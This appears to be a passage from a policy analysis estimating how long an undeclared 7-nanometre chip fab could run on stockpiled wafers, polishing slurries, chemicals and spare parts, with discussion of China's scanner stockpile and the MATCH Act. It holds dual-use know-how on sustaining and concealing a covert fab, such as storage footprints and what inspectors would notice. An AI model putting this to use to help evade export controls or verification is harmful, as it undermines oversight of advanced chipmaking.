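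Fabs can reuse test wafers by reclaiming them. A reclaim plant strips off the films with acid, polishes away the damaged surface, then cleans and inspects the wafer. Each round makes the wafer thinner, which limits how many times it can be reclaimed. Some fabs send their wafers to outside firms, but a hidden fab would probably have to reclaim its own, using some of its acid and slurry.

Public figures on test wafer use at advanced fabs are hard to find. The table assumes that the fab uses 30 test wafers for every 100 production wafers and can use each one five times by reclaiming it between uses. Reclaimed wafers would then meet 80 percent of the need for test wafers.

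| | Production wafers | Test wafers, no reclaim | Test wafers, with reclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wafers per year | 120,000 | 36,000 | 7,200 |
| Weight | 15 tonnes | 4.6 tonnes | 0.9 tonnes |
| Boxes of 25 | 4,800 | 1,440 | 290 |
| Floor area, stacked five high | 170 m² | 50 m² | 10 m² |

If the fab needed as many test wafers as production wafers and reclaimed none, the whole stock would still take up only about 350 square metres of floor, not counting aisles. An operator who ran short of test wafers could also use production wafers that had failed inspection.

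### How many wafers chipmakers have stockpiled

Commercial chipmakers have held large stocks of wafers in recent years. They hoarded wafers during the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, as Wafer World noted in 2022, and signed contracts to buy fixed volumes for years. When demand fell, they had to keep accepting wafers they didn't need (Keating, 2026, *Sumco Soars*).

SUMCO, a Japanese company with about a quarter of the world wafer market, gave the clearest figures in a late 2023 results briefing, transcribed in Alpha Spread's *Sumco Corp*. Its chairman, Mayuki Hashimoto, said that contracts covered all of its 300 mm wafers until 2026, and that customers' stocks of epitaxial wafers for logic chips were at a record high. Some customers had no warehouse space left, so SUMCO let them postpone deliveries. Hashimoto estimated that chipmakers had bought about 10 million wafers too many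 between 2020 and 2022.

Ten million wafers would supply the reference fab for 83 years. They would last the whole industry only about five weeks, since the world's 300 mm fabs can process roughly 9 million a month. The ten million figure is rough because Hashimoto estimated it by comparing purchases with a trend based on world GDP, not by counting wafers in warehouses.

Shipment figures suggest it is about the right size. According to Semiconductor Digest (2025), shipments fell from 14,713 million square inches in 2022 to 12,602 million in 2023, a drop equal to 19 million 300 mm wafers. Siltronic's *Annual Report 2023* attributes the German wafer maker's lost sales to customers' high stocks and describes the end markets as practically stable. SEMI attributes the fall in shipments to both weaker demand for chips and excess stock.

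The surplus lasted for years, but much of it was of little use for advanced chips. In GuruFocus' *Q3 2024 Sumco Corp Earnings Presentation Transcript* (2024), Hashimoto mentioned a logic customer with almost no leading-edge wafers in stock, while others held very large stocks for older chips. Logic customers were still buying more wafers than they used in early 2026, according to a SUMCO briefing transcribed by Stock Alarm, and the excess was again in older products. SUMCO's charts omit how many months the stocks would last, and no chipmaker seems to publish that figure.

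By mid-2026 it was unclear how much of the surplus remained. Keating, who writes an independent newsletter on the chip industry, said in May that stocks were still mostly at record levels. Siltronic's *Half Year Financial Report 2026* (2026) found stocks largely back to normal at logic manufacturers, though its assessment also covers finished and half-finished chips. It added that memory makers were beginning to rebuild their wafer stocks as a "precautionary reserve".

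Wafer shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 13.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). SUMCO expects demand to exceed supply until 2028, according to HardverFokusz's *2028-ig tarthat a globális szilíciumostya-hiány* (2026). Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that some of SUMCO's customers were adding to their stocks over supply concerns. Micron signed a ten-year contract with the Taiwanese supplier GlobalWafers, providing $500 million in support. Chen (2026), in *Micron's 10-year deal with GlobalWafers signals tighter 12-inch supply*, calls it the longest such agreement in the supplier's history.

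These stocks show that chipmakers can store very large numbers of wafers. They are weaker evidence of how long wafers last in storage, because a fab normally uses its oldest wafers first. A warehouse can stay full for three years without any wafer spending more than a few months in it. No government seems to have announced a wafer reserve like the one China is planning for helium.

### When wafers could stop the fab

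An operator who relied on ordinary commercial stocks could run out of wafers before anything else. The logic customer with almost no leading-edge wafers would have had none left to start within days of a cutoff, although it could have finished those already on the line.

A state with its own wafer industry might keep such a fab supplied. Hashimoto estimated in 2024 that China was making about 1 million wafers, apparently per month, most of them test wafers. The reference fab needs 1 percent of that number. China's leading maker of 300 mm wafers loses money on them but is likely to continue production. *China wafer champion turns to US$1.6B overhaul to stop losses* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the company is putting 11.45 billion yuan into its main wafer subsidiary.

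It is unclear whether Chinese wafers are good enough for a 7-nanometre process, but a state willing to accept low yields could probably use some of them. Hashimoto said that two Japanese companies supplied almost all wafers for leading-edge logic and that the quality of Chinese wafers didn't appear to be very good. However, he was describing a competitor, and some of the leading-edge wafers he had in mind are for chips two or three generations beyond the reference fab's. SUMCO was considering making wafers for 7- and 5-nanometre chips in modernised older plants, which suggests that these wafers are less demanding to make.

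A fab that had prepared would have little trouble stockpiling enough wafers, because it needs fewer months' supply of them than of other materials. Each blank wafer is needed only at the start of the three-month production cycle, so if the fab's resist stays usable for 12 months, the fab can use only about nine months' worth of wafers, or 90,000 wafers in 3,600 boxes. If the state could make fresh resist and wanted to run the fab for five years, it would need at most 24,000 boxes, which would cover about 860 square metres, not counting aisles. The last of those wafers would be close to the end of their assumed usable life when the fab used them.

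## Polishing slurries and wet chemicals: the bulkiest stock

A year's supply of blank wafers fits in five large shipping containers. The liquids that polish and clean those wafers take up about five times as much room, roughly 1,700 cubic metres. Polishing slurries make up over a quarter of that volume and usually have a shelf life of a year or less. The rest are mostly very pure versions of common industrial chemicals, which last much longer in storage.

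### What is in a slurry

A slurry is a suspension of hard particles in water. The American supplier Entegris gives typical particle sizes of 30 to 200 nanometres and typical concentrations of 0.3 to 12 percent by weight. The particles are usually silica, alumina or ceria (cerium oxide). Chemicals in the water soften the wafer's surface, and the particles rub the softened layer away. Johl and Singh's *Optimum process performance through better CMP slurry management* lists oxidisers, polymers, dispersants and surfactants among the additives.

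*Mixing and Handling Challenges with Next Gen Slurries* (Aparece and Maxim, 2021) reports that early slurries had four or five components and some newer ones have twelve or more. In an interview published by DuPont (2016), a slurry executive at Dow said that a fab needs six to eight different slurries to make the transistors, before any metal wiring.

| Slurry | What it polishes | Main risks in storage | What the fab usually adds |
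|---|---|---|---|
| Silica | Silicon dioxide | Freezing, clumping | Water |
| Ceria | Silicon dioxide around the transistors | Settling, clumping | Water, sometimes a second liquid |
| Metal slurries | Tungsten, copper | Clumping, breakdown of additives | Hydrogen peroxide, sometimes water |

### How slurry ages

The particles in a slurry stay apart because they carry the same electric charge or because a polymer coats them. If the charge weakens or the polymer breaks down, particles that collide stick together, and the clumps can scratch the wafer. In *Analysis of large particle count in fumed silica slurries*, Remsen, Anjur and colleagues (2006) found that the number of scratches rose in proportion to the number of large particles, and that the particles responsible were more than 0.68 micrometres across.

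Even a stable slurry slowly settles, but the fab can usually stir it back into suspension. Freezing does permanent damage because growing ice crystals push the particles into clumps that remain after the slurry thaws. Remet's *Effects of Freezing Conditions on Colloidal Silica* recommends storage above 2 °C. Johl and Singh warn against temperatures of 10 °C or below for many slurries, and against about 45 °C or above. A slurry store may therefore need heating in winter, unlike a photoresist store, which needs refrigeration.

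The organic additives cause other problems. They react with the abrasive and with any oxidiser, and microbes can feed on them.

In *The Stability Evaluation of Ceria Slurry Using Polymer Dispersants with Varying Contents* (2024), Hwang, Park and Kim stored ceria slurries for three months under four sets of conditions. The particles in a commercial slurry started at 228 nanometres.

| Storage for three months | Particle size at the end | Growth |
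|---|---|---|
| 25 °C, sealed | 246 nm | 8% |
| 4 °C | 260 nm | 14% |
| 60 °C | 289 nm | 27% |
| 25 °C, open to the air | 337 nm | 48% |

The slurry kept best in a sealed container at room temperature, so refrigeration probably wouldn't extend its life as it does for some of the coatings used with photoresist. *A Study on Polymer Dispersants in CMP Ceria Slurry* (Cho, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, shorter test involving two of the same chemists. Ceria slurries kept at 25 and 60 °C for six weeks showed no progressive particle growth at either temperature. The measured size fell in several of them, possibly because larger clumps had settled out.

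Neither experiment shows that old slurry polishes well. Both tracked typical particle sizes, but scratches come from rare particles several times larger. Cho and colleagues also shook their samples before each measurement, and they caution that their results are not direct evidence of polishing performance. Three months is also short compared with the life of a stockpile.

Slurry also ages in the fab's pipes, where pumps and valves can force particles together. Semiconductor Digest reports that slurry typically circulates about 100 times before the fab uses it. In a test described by Johl and Singh, some pumping systems produced more large particles within an hour. But Mega Fluid Systems (2020), which makes such equipment, circulated a silica slurry for twice the time its customer normally allowed and found no abnormal particle growth. A fab that slowed production to save materials would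 have to mix smaller batches, or the slurry would spend longer in the pipes.

### Why the peroxide goes in last

Metal slurries need an oxidiser, usually hydrogen peroxide, to turn the metal's surface into a softer oxide. The peroxide starts to decompose into water and oxygen once it is mixed in. The patent *Stabilization of peroxygen-containing slurries used in a chemical mechanical planarization* gives a common loss rate of about 0.1 percentage points a day. In one tungsten slurry, about 60 percent of the peroxide remained after nine days.

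In the patent's example, a polishing process starts with 2 percent peroxide in the slurry and needs at least 1.5 percent. At the common rate of loss, the slurry would be too weak after five days. Light, heat and alkaline conditions speed up the decomposition, but the inventors found that traces of metals such as iron and copper can have the largest effect. They slowed the decomposition with sodium pyrophosphate, which binds the metals, but several other binding agents sped it up.

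It is simpler to store the peroxide separately and add it in the fab. One copper slurry takes one part peroxide to 14.8 parts slurry, according to *Hyperbolic Metamaterial Filter for Angle-independent TM-Transmission in Imaging Applications* (2022). Keeping the two apart saves little space, but the slurry can last for months instead of days. Some other slurries come in two parts because the mixture wouldn't keep. The fab then needs equipment to blend the parts accurately, since too much or too little peroxide changes how fast the slurry removes metal.

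A Texas Instruments patent application by Leng describes a slurry that causes fewer defects if the fab lets it stand for at least four days after blending.

### How long the stock would stay usable

Suppliers rarely publish shelf lives for individual slurries. Semiconductor Digest reports that most polishing supplies last roughly 6 to 12 months, which limits how much chipmakers can hold. If the stock is three months old on average when deliveries stop, as assumed for photoresist, six months is again a reasonable nominal value for L.

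An operator could salvage some of the older slurry. *Fumed Silica Slurry Stabilizing Methods for Chemical Mechanical Polishing* reports that letting one kind of silica slurry settle for seven days removed particles larger than one micrometre. Filters can catch smaller particles. In a test by Entegris, which sells filters, they retained about 95 percent of particles larger than 0.43 micrometres in an artificially aged slurry.

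However, measurements presented to NCCAVS (2014), a regional chapter of the American Vacuum Society, linked defects to changes in the slurry that a filter did not remove. A filter also cannot replace a polymer that has broken down. As with photoresist, the losses compound over repeated steps. If old slurry ruins 1 percent of the chips at each of 20 polishes, 82 percent survive, but if it ruins 5 percent each time, only 36 percent do.

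A reasonable guess is that sealed slurry stays usable for eighteen months if the operator tests and filters every batch. There seem to be no public tests of slurry that old on a 7-nanometre process. Simple silica slurries may last longer, and copper slurries may fail sooner because they contain more organic additives.

Each wafer needs copper slurry until it is almost finished, because the wiring goes on after the transistors. If the slurry became unusable before the other materials did, the fab would lose nearly all the wafers on the line. A fab whose fine-feature resist lasted 12 months would need usable copper slurry for perhaps two months longer, to finish the wafers already past the finest layers.

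### How much slurry the reference fab uses

A simple estimate assumes 0.2 litres of slurry for each polish and 20 polishes for each wafer:

0.2 L × 20 polishes × 10,000 wafers = 40,000 litres a month.

A year's supply is 480 cubic metres, which would fill 480 of the one-cubic-metre plastic tanks commonly used to ship liquids. Stacked two high, the tanks would cover about 290 square metres, not counting aisles.

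The figures for slurry per polish and polishes per wafer may both be too low. Hwang and colleagues fed 180 millilitres a minute onto 200 mm wafers and polished each for one minute. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so it would need about 0.4 litres for the same dose per square centimetre. Twenty polishes is reasonable for a chip that needs one for each of 13 copper wiring layers and seven before them. But fabs often polish each copper layer with one slurry for the copper and another for the thin barrier metal beneath it, which would bring the total to about 33. At 0.4 litres each, a year's supply would be nearly 1,600 cubic metres.

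Storing slurry as a concentrate can reduce its volume considerably. Fabs already receive some oxide slurries as concentrates and dilute them with water, as the patent *Chemical mechanical polishing slurry system having an activator solution* describes. Cho and colleagues milled their ceria at 30 percent concentration and polished with it at 0.68 percent, so each kilogram of concentrate made 44 kilograms of slurry. The reduction is smaller for silica if the slurry needs more of it. Ecolab sells silica suspensions with 30 to 50 percent solids, and a kilogram at 30 percent makes six kilograms of slurry at 5 percent.

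Aparece and Maxim warn that the extra solids and chemicals in a more concentrated slurry can shorten its shelf life and make it settle into layers.

### Making fresh slurry

The state could avoid much of the ageing by storing dry abrasive and making slurry when the fab needs it. Ceria and silica powders hardly change if they stay dry. A year's slurry contains between 1.4 and 58 tonnes of abrasive, at concentrations of 0.3 to 12 percent.

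Making a slurry is easier than making a photoresist, at least for slurries that polish silicon dioxide. Hwang and colleagues heated cerium carbonate to 800 °C, milled the resulting ceria with water and a polymer for three hours, and diluted it. Their best slurry removed oxide as fast as a commercial one, and slightly more evenly. But they tested it on wafers with a plain film, which are much less demanding to polish than patterned wafers with 7-nanometre transistors.

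Copper and barrier slurries are harder to copy because they have to remove one metal quickly without corroding it or hollowing out the wires, and their recipes depend on several organic compounds. Aparece and Maxim note that chemists analysing a modern slurry have trouble separating similar polymers and surfactants, and that suppliers may modify a slurry for one customer. The market is also concentrated. TECHCET reported in 2024 that Fujifilm had 31 percent of the slurry market and more than half of the copper segment.

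A fab can change slurries if it has time to test the new one. When Cabot stopped making an oxide slurry, SVTC Technologies (2010), a development fab operator, planned to compare a replacement's polishing rate, evenness and particle counts and to collect data for three months. A 7-nanometre process would probably need longer. A hidden fab that depended on homemade copper slurry would have to qualify it before deliveries stopped.

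### Pads and filters

A polishing pad is a polyurethane disc that wears out because the polisher repeatedly scrapes it with a diamond-covered disc to keep its surface rough. At 20 polishes a wafer, the reference fab does 200,000 polishes a month. If each pad lasts for 1,000 polishes, the fab needs 200 pads a month, or 2,400 a year. The pad life is a guess, but pads are thin. If each packed pad is 76 cm across and 5 mm thick, a year's supply occupies only about 7 cubic metres.

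Pad life depends partly on the slurry. A Texas Instruments fab making 200 mm wafers extended the life of its pads and diamond discs by 50 percent when it switched to a copper slurry with less abrasive, according to a report to NCCAVS (2011).

Polishing pads probably stay usable for several years in sealed packaging, away from heat and light. The adhesive on the back may fail before the polyurethane does. Buying pads is a bigger concern than storing them, since DuPont holds over half of the market, according to TECHCET.

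Slurry filters are plastic cartridges with pores down to about 0.2 micrometres. Unused ones should also keep for years, but a fab running on old slurry would need more, because clumps in the slurry clog the pores. The operator could buy extra filters, which take up little space.

### Acids, solvents and developer

The liquids that clean wafers are much simpler than slurries. The fab cleans blank wafers with ammonia, hydrogen peroxide and hydrofluoric acid (hydrogen fluoride in water). It also needs sulphuric acid, which it mixes with peroxide to strip off used resist, and isopropanol, which helps dry wafers without leaving marks. The resist developer is usually a dilute solution of a base called TMAH.

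No chipmaker seems to publish how much of each slurry or chemical it uses per wafer, so the doses in the table are guesses and could be wrong by a factor of two or three. They are for tools that spray one wafer at a time. Tools that dip many wafers in the same bath often use less.

| Chemical as delivered | Assumed use | Per wafer | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphuric acid, 96% | 20 cleans, 250 mL each | 5 L | 600 m³ |
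| Hydrogen peroxide, 30% | Mixed with the acid, ammonia and slurry | 2 L | 240 m³ |
| Isopropanol | 40 dryings, 50 mL each | 2 L | 240 m³ |
| Ammonia solution, 29% | 20 cleans, 25 mL each | 0.5 L | 60 m³ |
| Developer concentrate, 25% | 85 layers, 60 mL each after dilution | 0.5 L | 60 m³ |
| Hydrofluoric acid, 49% | 20 cleans, 10 mL each before dilution | 0.2 L | 24 m³ |

The total is about 1,200 cubic metres a year, two and a half times the basic estimate for slurry. Buying the developer already diluted to about 2.4 percent would add another 550 cubic metres, nearly all of it water that the fab could purify itself.

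Most of these chemicals are stable. Sulphuric acid doesn't decompose at room temperature, though it absorbs water from the air. Hydrofluoric acid keeps in plastic containers but attacks glass. Ammonia solution weakens only if ammonia gas escapes, and developer weakens if it absorbs carbon dioxide. Isopropanol can slowly form peroxides when exposed to air and light, but a sealed tank prevents this.

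Hydrogen peroxide is the least stable of the wet chemicals, but it lasts far longer alone than in a slurry. In a clean, cool tank it may lose only about 1 percent of its strength a year. The tank needs a vent, because a litre of 30 percent peroxide releases more than 100 litres of oxygen if it decomposes completely. Metal contamination can make it decompose dangerously fast.

Stored chemicals will usually become too impure to use before they become too weak. Advanced fabs need chemicals with metal impurities measured in parts per trillion, and a liquid can pick up more metal than that from its tank, pipes or valves over a year or two. A short shelf-life guarantee therefore makes sense for ordinary customers, but the operator of an undeclared fab could test old stock and purify it again.

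### What a chemical industry can purify at home

Sulphuric acid, ammonia, peroxide and isopropanol are bulk products in any large chemical industry, with uses that include making fertiliser, bleaching paper and dissolving paints. The methods for purifying them are well known. A plant can distil isopropanol, pass peroxide through resins that capture metals, and dissolve purified ammonia gas in ultrapure water. Reducing impurities to parts per trillion is still difficult, because every pipe and container must be just as clean and the laboratory must be able to measure such small traces.

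A state that has mastered purification can make these chemicals from the ordinary industrial product, so it needs a purification plant and spare filters and resins instead of a year's stock. The fab could also redistil some of its used isopropanol and perhaps reprocess some of its acid.

Hydrofluoric acid is a bulk chemical, but the high-purity grade can still be a bottleneck. Japan, for example, included hydrogen fluoride in its 2019 export controls on South Korea. But the reference fab needs only about 24 cubic metres a year, so a state that couldn't purify its own could store five years' supply in 120 one-cubic-metre tanks, although a leak could kill people nearby.

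Fewer companies make TMAH than the common acids, but it is a single known compound, and the concentrate is compact enough to stockpile. It is harder to replace the cleaners that remove slurry residue after polishing and the mixtures that remove residue after etching. Like slurries, these liquids often have confidential recipes, so a hidden fab would have to stock them or develop its own versions in advance.

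### Would the tanks look unusual?

A year's sulphuric acid for the reference fab would fit in one tank 10 metres across and 8 metres high. The acid would weigh about 1,100 tonnes, less than a large sulphuric acid plant can make in a day. A year's isopropanol would fill about eight road tankers. Tanks holding these amounts would not stand out by their size beside an ordinary chemical plant, but they would be harder to explain beside a building with no obvious need for acid or solvent.

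How the fab keeps the liquids clean is more distinctive. Chip-grade chemicals need tanks lined with very pure plastic, fine filters and often a blanket of nitrogen, while slurry needs stirrers and storage kept above freezing. Drug makers and other industries also use some of this equipment, but chemicals with only parts per trillion of metal are much rarer outside chipmaking. An inspector would therefore learn more from sampling a tank's contents than from measuring its size.

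## Spare parts and servicing: the stock whose use cannot be predicted

A fab uses acid and slurry at a fairly steady rate, so an operator can predict when each will run out. Machine failures are harder to plan for. A power supply might run for ten years or fail next week, and one missing part can idle a machine that cost tens of millions of dollars. The fab also depends on visits from the toolmakers' engineers, which it can't stockpile.

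### Parts that wear out on schedule

In an etching chamber, a ring of silicon or quartz surrounds the wafer and keeps the plasma uniform at the wafer's edge. The plasma slowly erodes the ring, so engineers replace it after a set number of hours, before it causes defects. Other parts also wear out, including quartz furnace tubes, which crack or cloud over, rubber seals in vacuum chambers, and the bearings and rotors in vacuum pumps, which need regular overhauls.

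The reference fab would need many of these parts, but they take up little room. If each wafer goes through 100 etching steps, with two minutes of plasma per step, the chambers would run plasma for a combined 400,000 hours a year. If each ring lasts 500 hours, the fab would use 800 rings a year, which would fill about 8 cubic metres when boxed.

The scanners' lasers wear out too, because fluorine and electrical discharges erode the electrodes in the chamber where the light forms. An immersion scanner's laser fires about 6,000 pulses a second, or 63 billion a year if it fires a third of the time. If each laser has two chambers and each chamber lasts 40 billion pulses, the fab's ten lasers use about 32 chambers a year. At half a cubic metre each, these would fill 16 cubic metres. The lifetimes and sizes are guesses, but even if the volumes are three times too low, a year's rings and chambers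 would fit in roughly one large shipping container.

Because this kind of wear is predictable, an operator who expects to use 32 chambers needs only a few more than 32. Slowing production also makes the stock last longer, since most of the wear comes from processing wafers.

Most spare parts keep for years. Quartz, silicon and ceramics hardly change in a sealed bag. Rubber seals harden and crack with age, but common types typically keep for five to ten years away from heat and light, and the fluorinated rubbers used in plasma chambers usually keep longer. Grease can separate, some capacitors in power supplies deteriorate if left unpowered for years, and certain laser optics need dry storage. All of these keep much longer than photoresist.

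### Parts that fail without warning

Other parts can fail at any time, including power supplies, control boards, sensors, and the motors that move a scanner's stages, which carry the wafer and the photomask. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a US House subcommittee, lists radio-frequency generators, gas-delivery units, optics and precision stages among the subsystems that make chipmaking tools hard to copy.

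Parts that wear out gradually can also fail at random. A pump can seize long before its overhaul is due, and lenses degrade slowly under 193-nanometre light but can also suffer sudden damage.

Optics are probably the hardest parts to replace. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss stopped supplying these parts for long.

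The endurance formula works poorly for parts like these. A control board that is switched on all day can fail whether or not the machine is processing anything, so halving production may do little to reduce failures. The formula also gives a single month in which the stock runs out, but stocks of a part that fails at random could run out on a range of dates, some more likely than others.

### How many spares are enough

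Engineers often model random failures with the Poisson distribution. If failures are independent and happen m times a year on average, the probability of exactly k failures in a year is

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

Suppose power supplies of one kind fail an average of six times a year in the reference fab. With six spares, the fab has only a 61 percent chance of having enough for the year. It needs ten for a 95 percent chance.

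Suppose a fab uses 200 kinds of part and expects six failures of each kind a year. Ten spares of any one kind have a 95 percent chance of lasting the year, but the chance that all 200 kinds last is 0.95^200, or about 0.00004. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the fab needs a 99.97 percent chance for each kind, which takes 16 spares of each.

The store would then hold 3,200 parts, of which the fab should expect to use 1,200 in the year. The other 2,000 would probably be left over, but the operator can't save money by not stocking them, because nobody knows beforehand which parts the fab will need.

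The table shows how the requirement changes with the failure rate.

| Expected failures in the period | Spares for a 95% chance, one kind of part | Spares of each kind for a 95% chance across 200 kinds | Stock as a multiple of expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 39 | 51 | 1.7 |

Parts that rarely fail need the most overstocking. If a part fails once in ten years across the whole fab, the operator still needs two spares to cover one year. Two spare sensors are affordable, but two spare lens assemblies are a heavy expense. Small fabs must overstock more relative to their use because they have fewer machines of each type, and so fewer failures to average over.

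The number of spares a fab needs grows more slowly than the period they must cover. At six expected failures a year, it needs 16 spares for one year. Over five years it expects 30 failures and needs 51 spares, rather than 80.

An operator who bought ten of each part would have an even chance of running out of at least one kind within about eight months. Buying sixteen of each would extend that to about sixteen months.

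These figures assume that failures are independent, but real failures can cluster. A power cut or contaminated cooling water could damage a dozen machines in an afternoon, and spares from one faulty batch might all fail early. The figure of 200 kinds of part is also only illustrative. A fab has far more, although many of them almost never fail.

### Running on too few spares

When a part runs out, the fab usually loses one machine, not the whole line. The reference fab could lose two of its ten scanners without reducing output, and with seven left it could still make almost 90 percent of its normal wafer output. It has no such margin where it has only one or two machines of a type.

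Engineers can also strip a dead scanner for parts to keep the others running. A donor machine contains at least one of almost every part, including optics that the operator may not be able to buy separately. By the table's standard, two donor scanners would provide enough spares for one year of every part that fails once in ten years across the fab, and four would provide enough for five years. Donors are much less useful for parts that fail often. Two extra power supplies of a kind that fails six times a year would last about four months.

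Swapping parts between scanners takes skill. The replacement may need realignment and recalibration, sometimes with software or instruments that only the toolmaker has. A stage that worked in one machine may not position wafers accurately enough in another.

Repair reduces the number of spares the fab needs. If technicians can fix half of all failed parts, a part that fails six times a year needs three replacements on average, and 11 spares of each kind are enough instead of 16. A good electronics workshop could probably repair many power supplies and control boards, but restoring a damaged lens is much harder.

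Local manufacturers can supply some parts. SemiWiki's *China's hoard of chip-making tools* quotes an equipment maker who found that China had copied an etching machine so well by 2023 that spare parts were interchangeable between the copy and the original. McGuire adds that toolmakers often design machines to accept subsystems from competing vendors. A Chinese fab that loses its American supplier may therefore be able to use a Japanese part, or eventually a Chinese one.

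Copied spare parts are more likely to help with etching and deposition than with lithography. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) found that Chinese companies were gaining market share in ion implantation, deposition, etching and cleaning tools, but lithography remained one of their weakest areas. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that China planned to make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year. A factory that can build a scanner can presumably make some spare parts for one, though these may not fit ASML's machines.

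### What China has stockpiled

Press reports in the autumn of 2026 described an enormous Chinese stockpile of ASML scanners. The figures cover complete machines, most of which may already be in use, and do not include the spare parts Chinese fabs hold.

The number most often quoted, 343, comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which advocates tighter export controls. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) dates the analysis to September. According to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), CTS counted the immersion scanners that Chinese chipmakers had received since 2012. Of these, 270 were the NXT:1980i model, which can make 7-nanometre chips with multiple patterning. Another 28 were newer models, which brings the sum to 298, though WinFuture gives the total as 296. It is unclear how many of these scanners still work.

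Delivery counts include machines already in use, so they don't measure how many are spare. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) describes the whole fleet as stockpiled. But *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, estimates that about 350 are in operation. If that is right, nearly all of the fleet is equipment in working fabs, including fabs that make memory and older chips.

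Some of the newest machines may still be in storage or awaiting installation, since more than half of the 343 arrived in two years. CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for a total of more than €11.6 billion, or around €65 million each. ASML's published accounts aren't detailed enough to check this. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also estimates about 90 for 2024, assuming that China bought 70 percent of the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped that year. According to McGuire, China bought only 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

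Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik* reports that the hoarded machines should be enough for several years of expansion. This estimate covers how long China could keep adding production lines without importing scanners, but not how long the existing lines could run without spare parts, which might be much shorter.

Still, a large national fleet would help a small hidden fab. The reference fab's ten scanners and four donors would make up about 4 percent of the fleet's 343 machines. At €65 million each, the donors would cost €260 million, which is a lot for spare parts, but a government could afford it. If China later replaced its foreign machines with local ones, the old fleet would supply even more parts.

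No public figure seems to exist for China's stock of spare parts. The House Select Committee found that Chinese customers paid the world's five largest toolmakers $38 billion in 2024, but that total combines machines and services. An operator could have filled a warehouse with spare laser chambers, and the purchase would not be noticeable in the total.

### After the American engineers left

In October 2022, the US government barred Americans from servicing any equipment at Chinese fabs that made advanced chips. McGuire, who previously worked on technology controls at the White House, told Congress that all American toolmakers then halted maintenance at those fabs, on site and remotely. They included Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose products include etching, deposition and inspection tools.

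The withdrawal did not stop production. Ten months later, in August 2023, Huawei began selling a phone with SMIC's 7-nanometre chips. In November 2025 McGuire described SMIC South, the site of China's largest 7-nanometre line, as still operating, with growing capacity and improving yields. No public figures seem to compare output just before and just after the withdrawal, so a temporary fall could have gone unnoticed.

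SMIC still had help from foreign engineers. McGuire reports that companies from allied countries kept staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies couldn't freely supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only half.

American parts may also have kept arriving. McGuire describes the most advanced Chinese fabs as "completely cut off from all U.S. technology", but in the same testimony he proposes that the US government conclude that such fabs have likely obtained machines and components in violation of the controls.

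The episode therefore shows that an advanced fab can keep running for years without American servicing if Dutch and Japanese companies still support it. It did not test the six-month forecast by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, who assumed that ASML's tools and servicing would be cut off too.

A *Financial Times* investigation from December 2025 found that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML scanners using parts from the secondary market and engineers from third-party companies. The upgraded machines could sustain 7-nanometre production, according to the investigation, which the House Select Committee on the CCP cites in a 2026 report on China's AI industry. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* predicts that such upgrades will recover a meaningful amount of advanced capacity.

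The committee also found that American officials struggle to learn where machines end up after a sale. To visit a fab, they need permission from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks or months to get, and Chinese security personnel escort them.

### The bill to stop allied servicing

The MATCH Act is the main proposal in Congress to close the gap left by Dutch and Japanese servicing. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. A late-March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), directs American officials to press allied governments to require licences for servicing at listed Chinese facilities and to refuse those licences as a matter of policy.

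ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the act would give allies 150 days to match the American rules. If they did not, the United States could impose its own rules on their companies, on the grounds that all their tools rely on American technology. The bill would also name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

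TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The bill's sponsors have removed some restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected, but the version Reuters saw still restricted sales of immersion scanners to all of China. By late November the proposal was part of the Senate's annual defence bill. @lithos_graphein says the Senate version would cut off servicing as well as sales.

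Allied governments oppose the MATCH Act. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise". It puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might not pass the bill before the new year.

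If it passes and the allies comply, China's fabs would provide the first real test of how long advanced scanners last without their maker's support.

### How long machines last without their makers

Supporters of a servicing ban expect it to work quickly. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a semiconductor manufacturing expert who says that ASML's scanners need the company's maintenance about every six months. CNAS expects China's immersion scanners to degrade significantly within a year without that maintenance. McGuire thinks China "likely could not continue to operate" them. The American Enterprise Institute also gives a service interval of six months, and warns that the fleet could run indefinitely with ASML's help.

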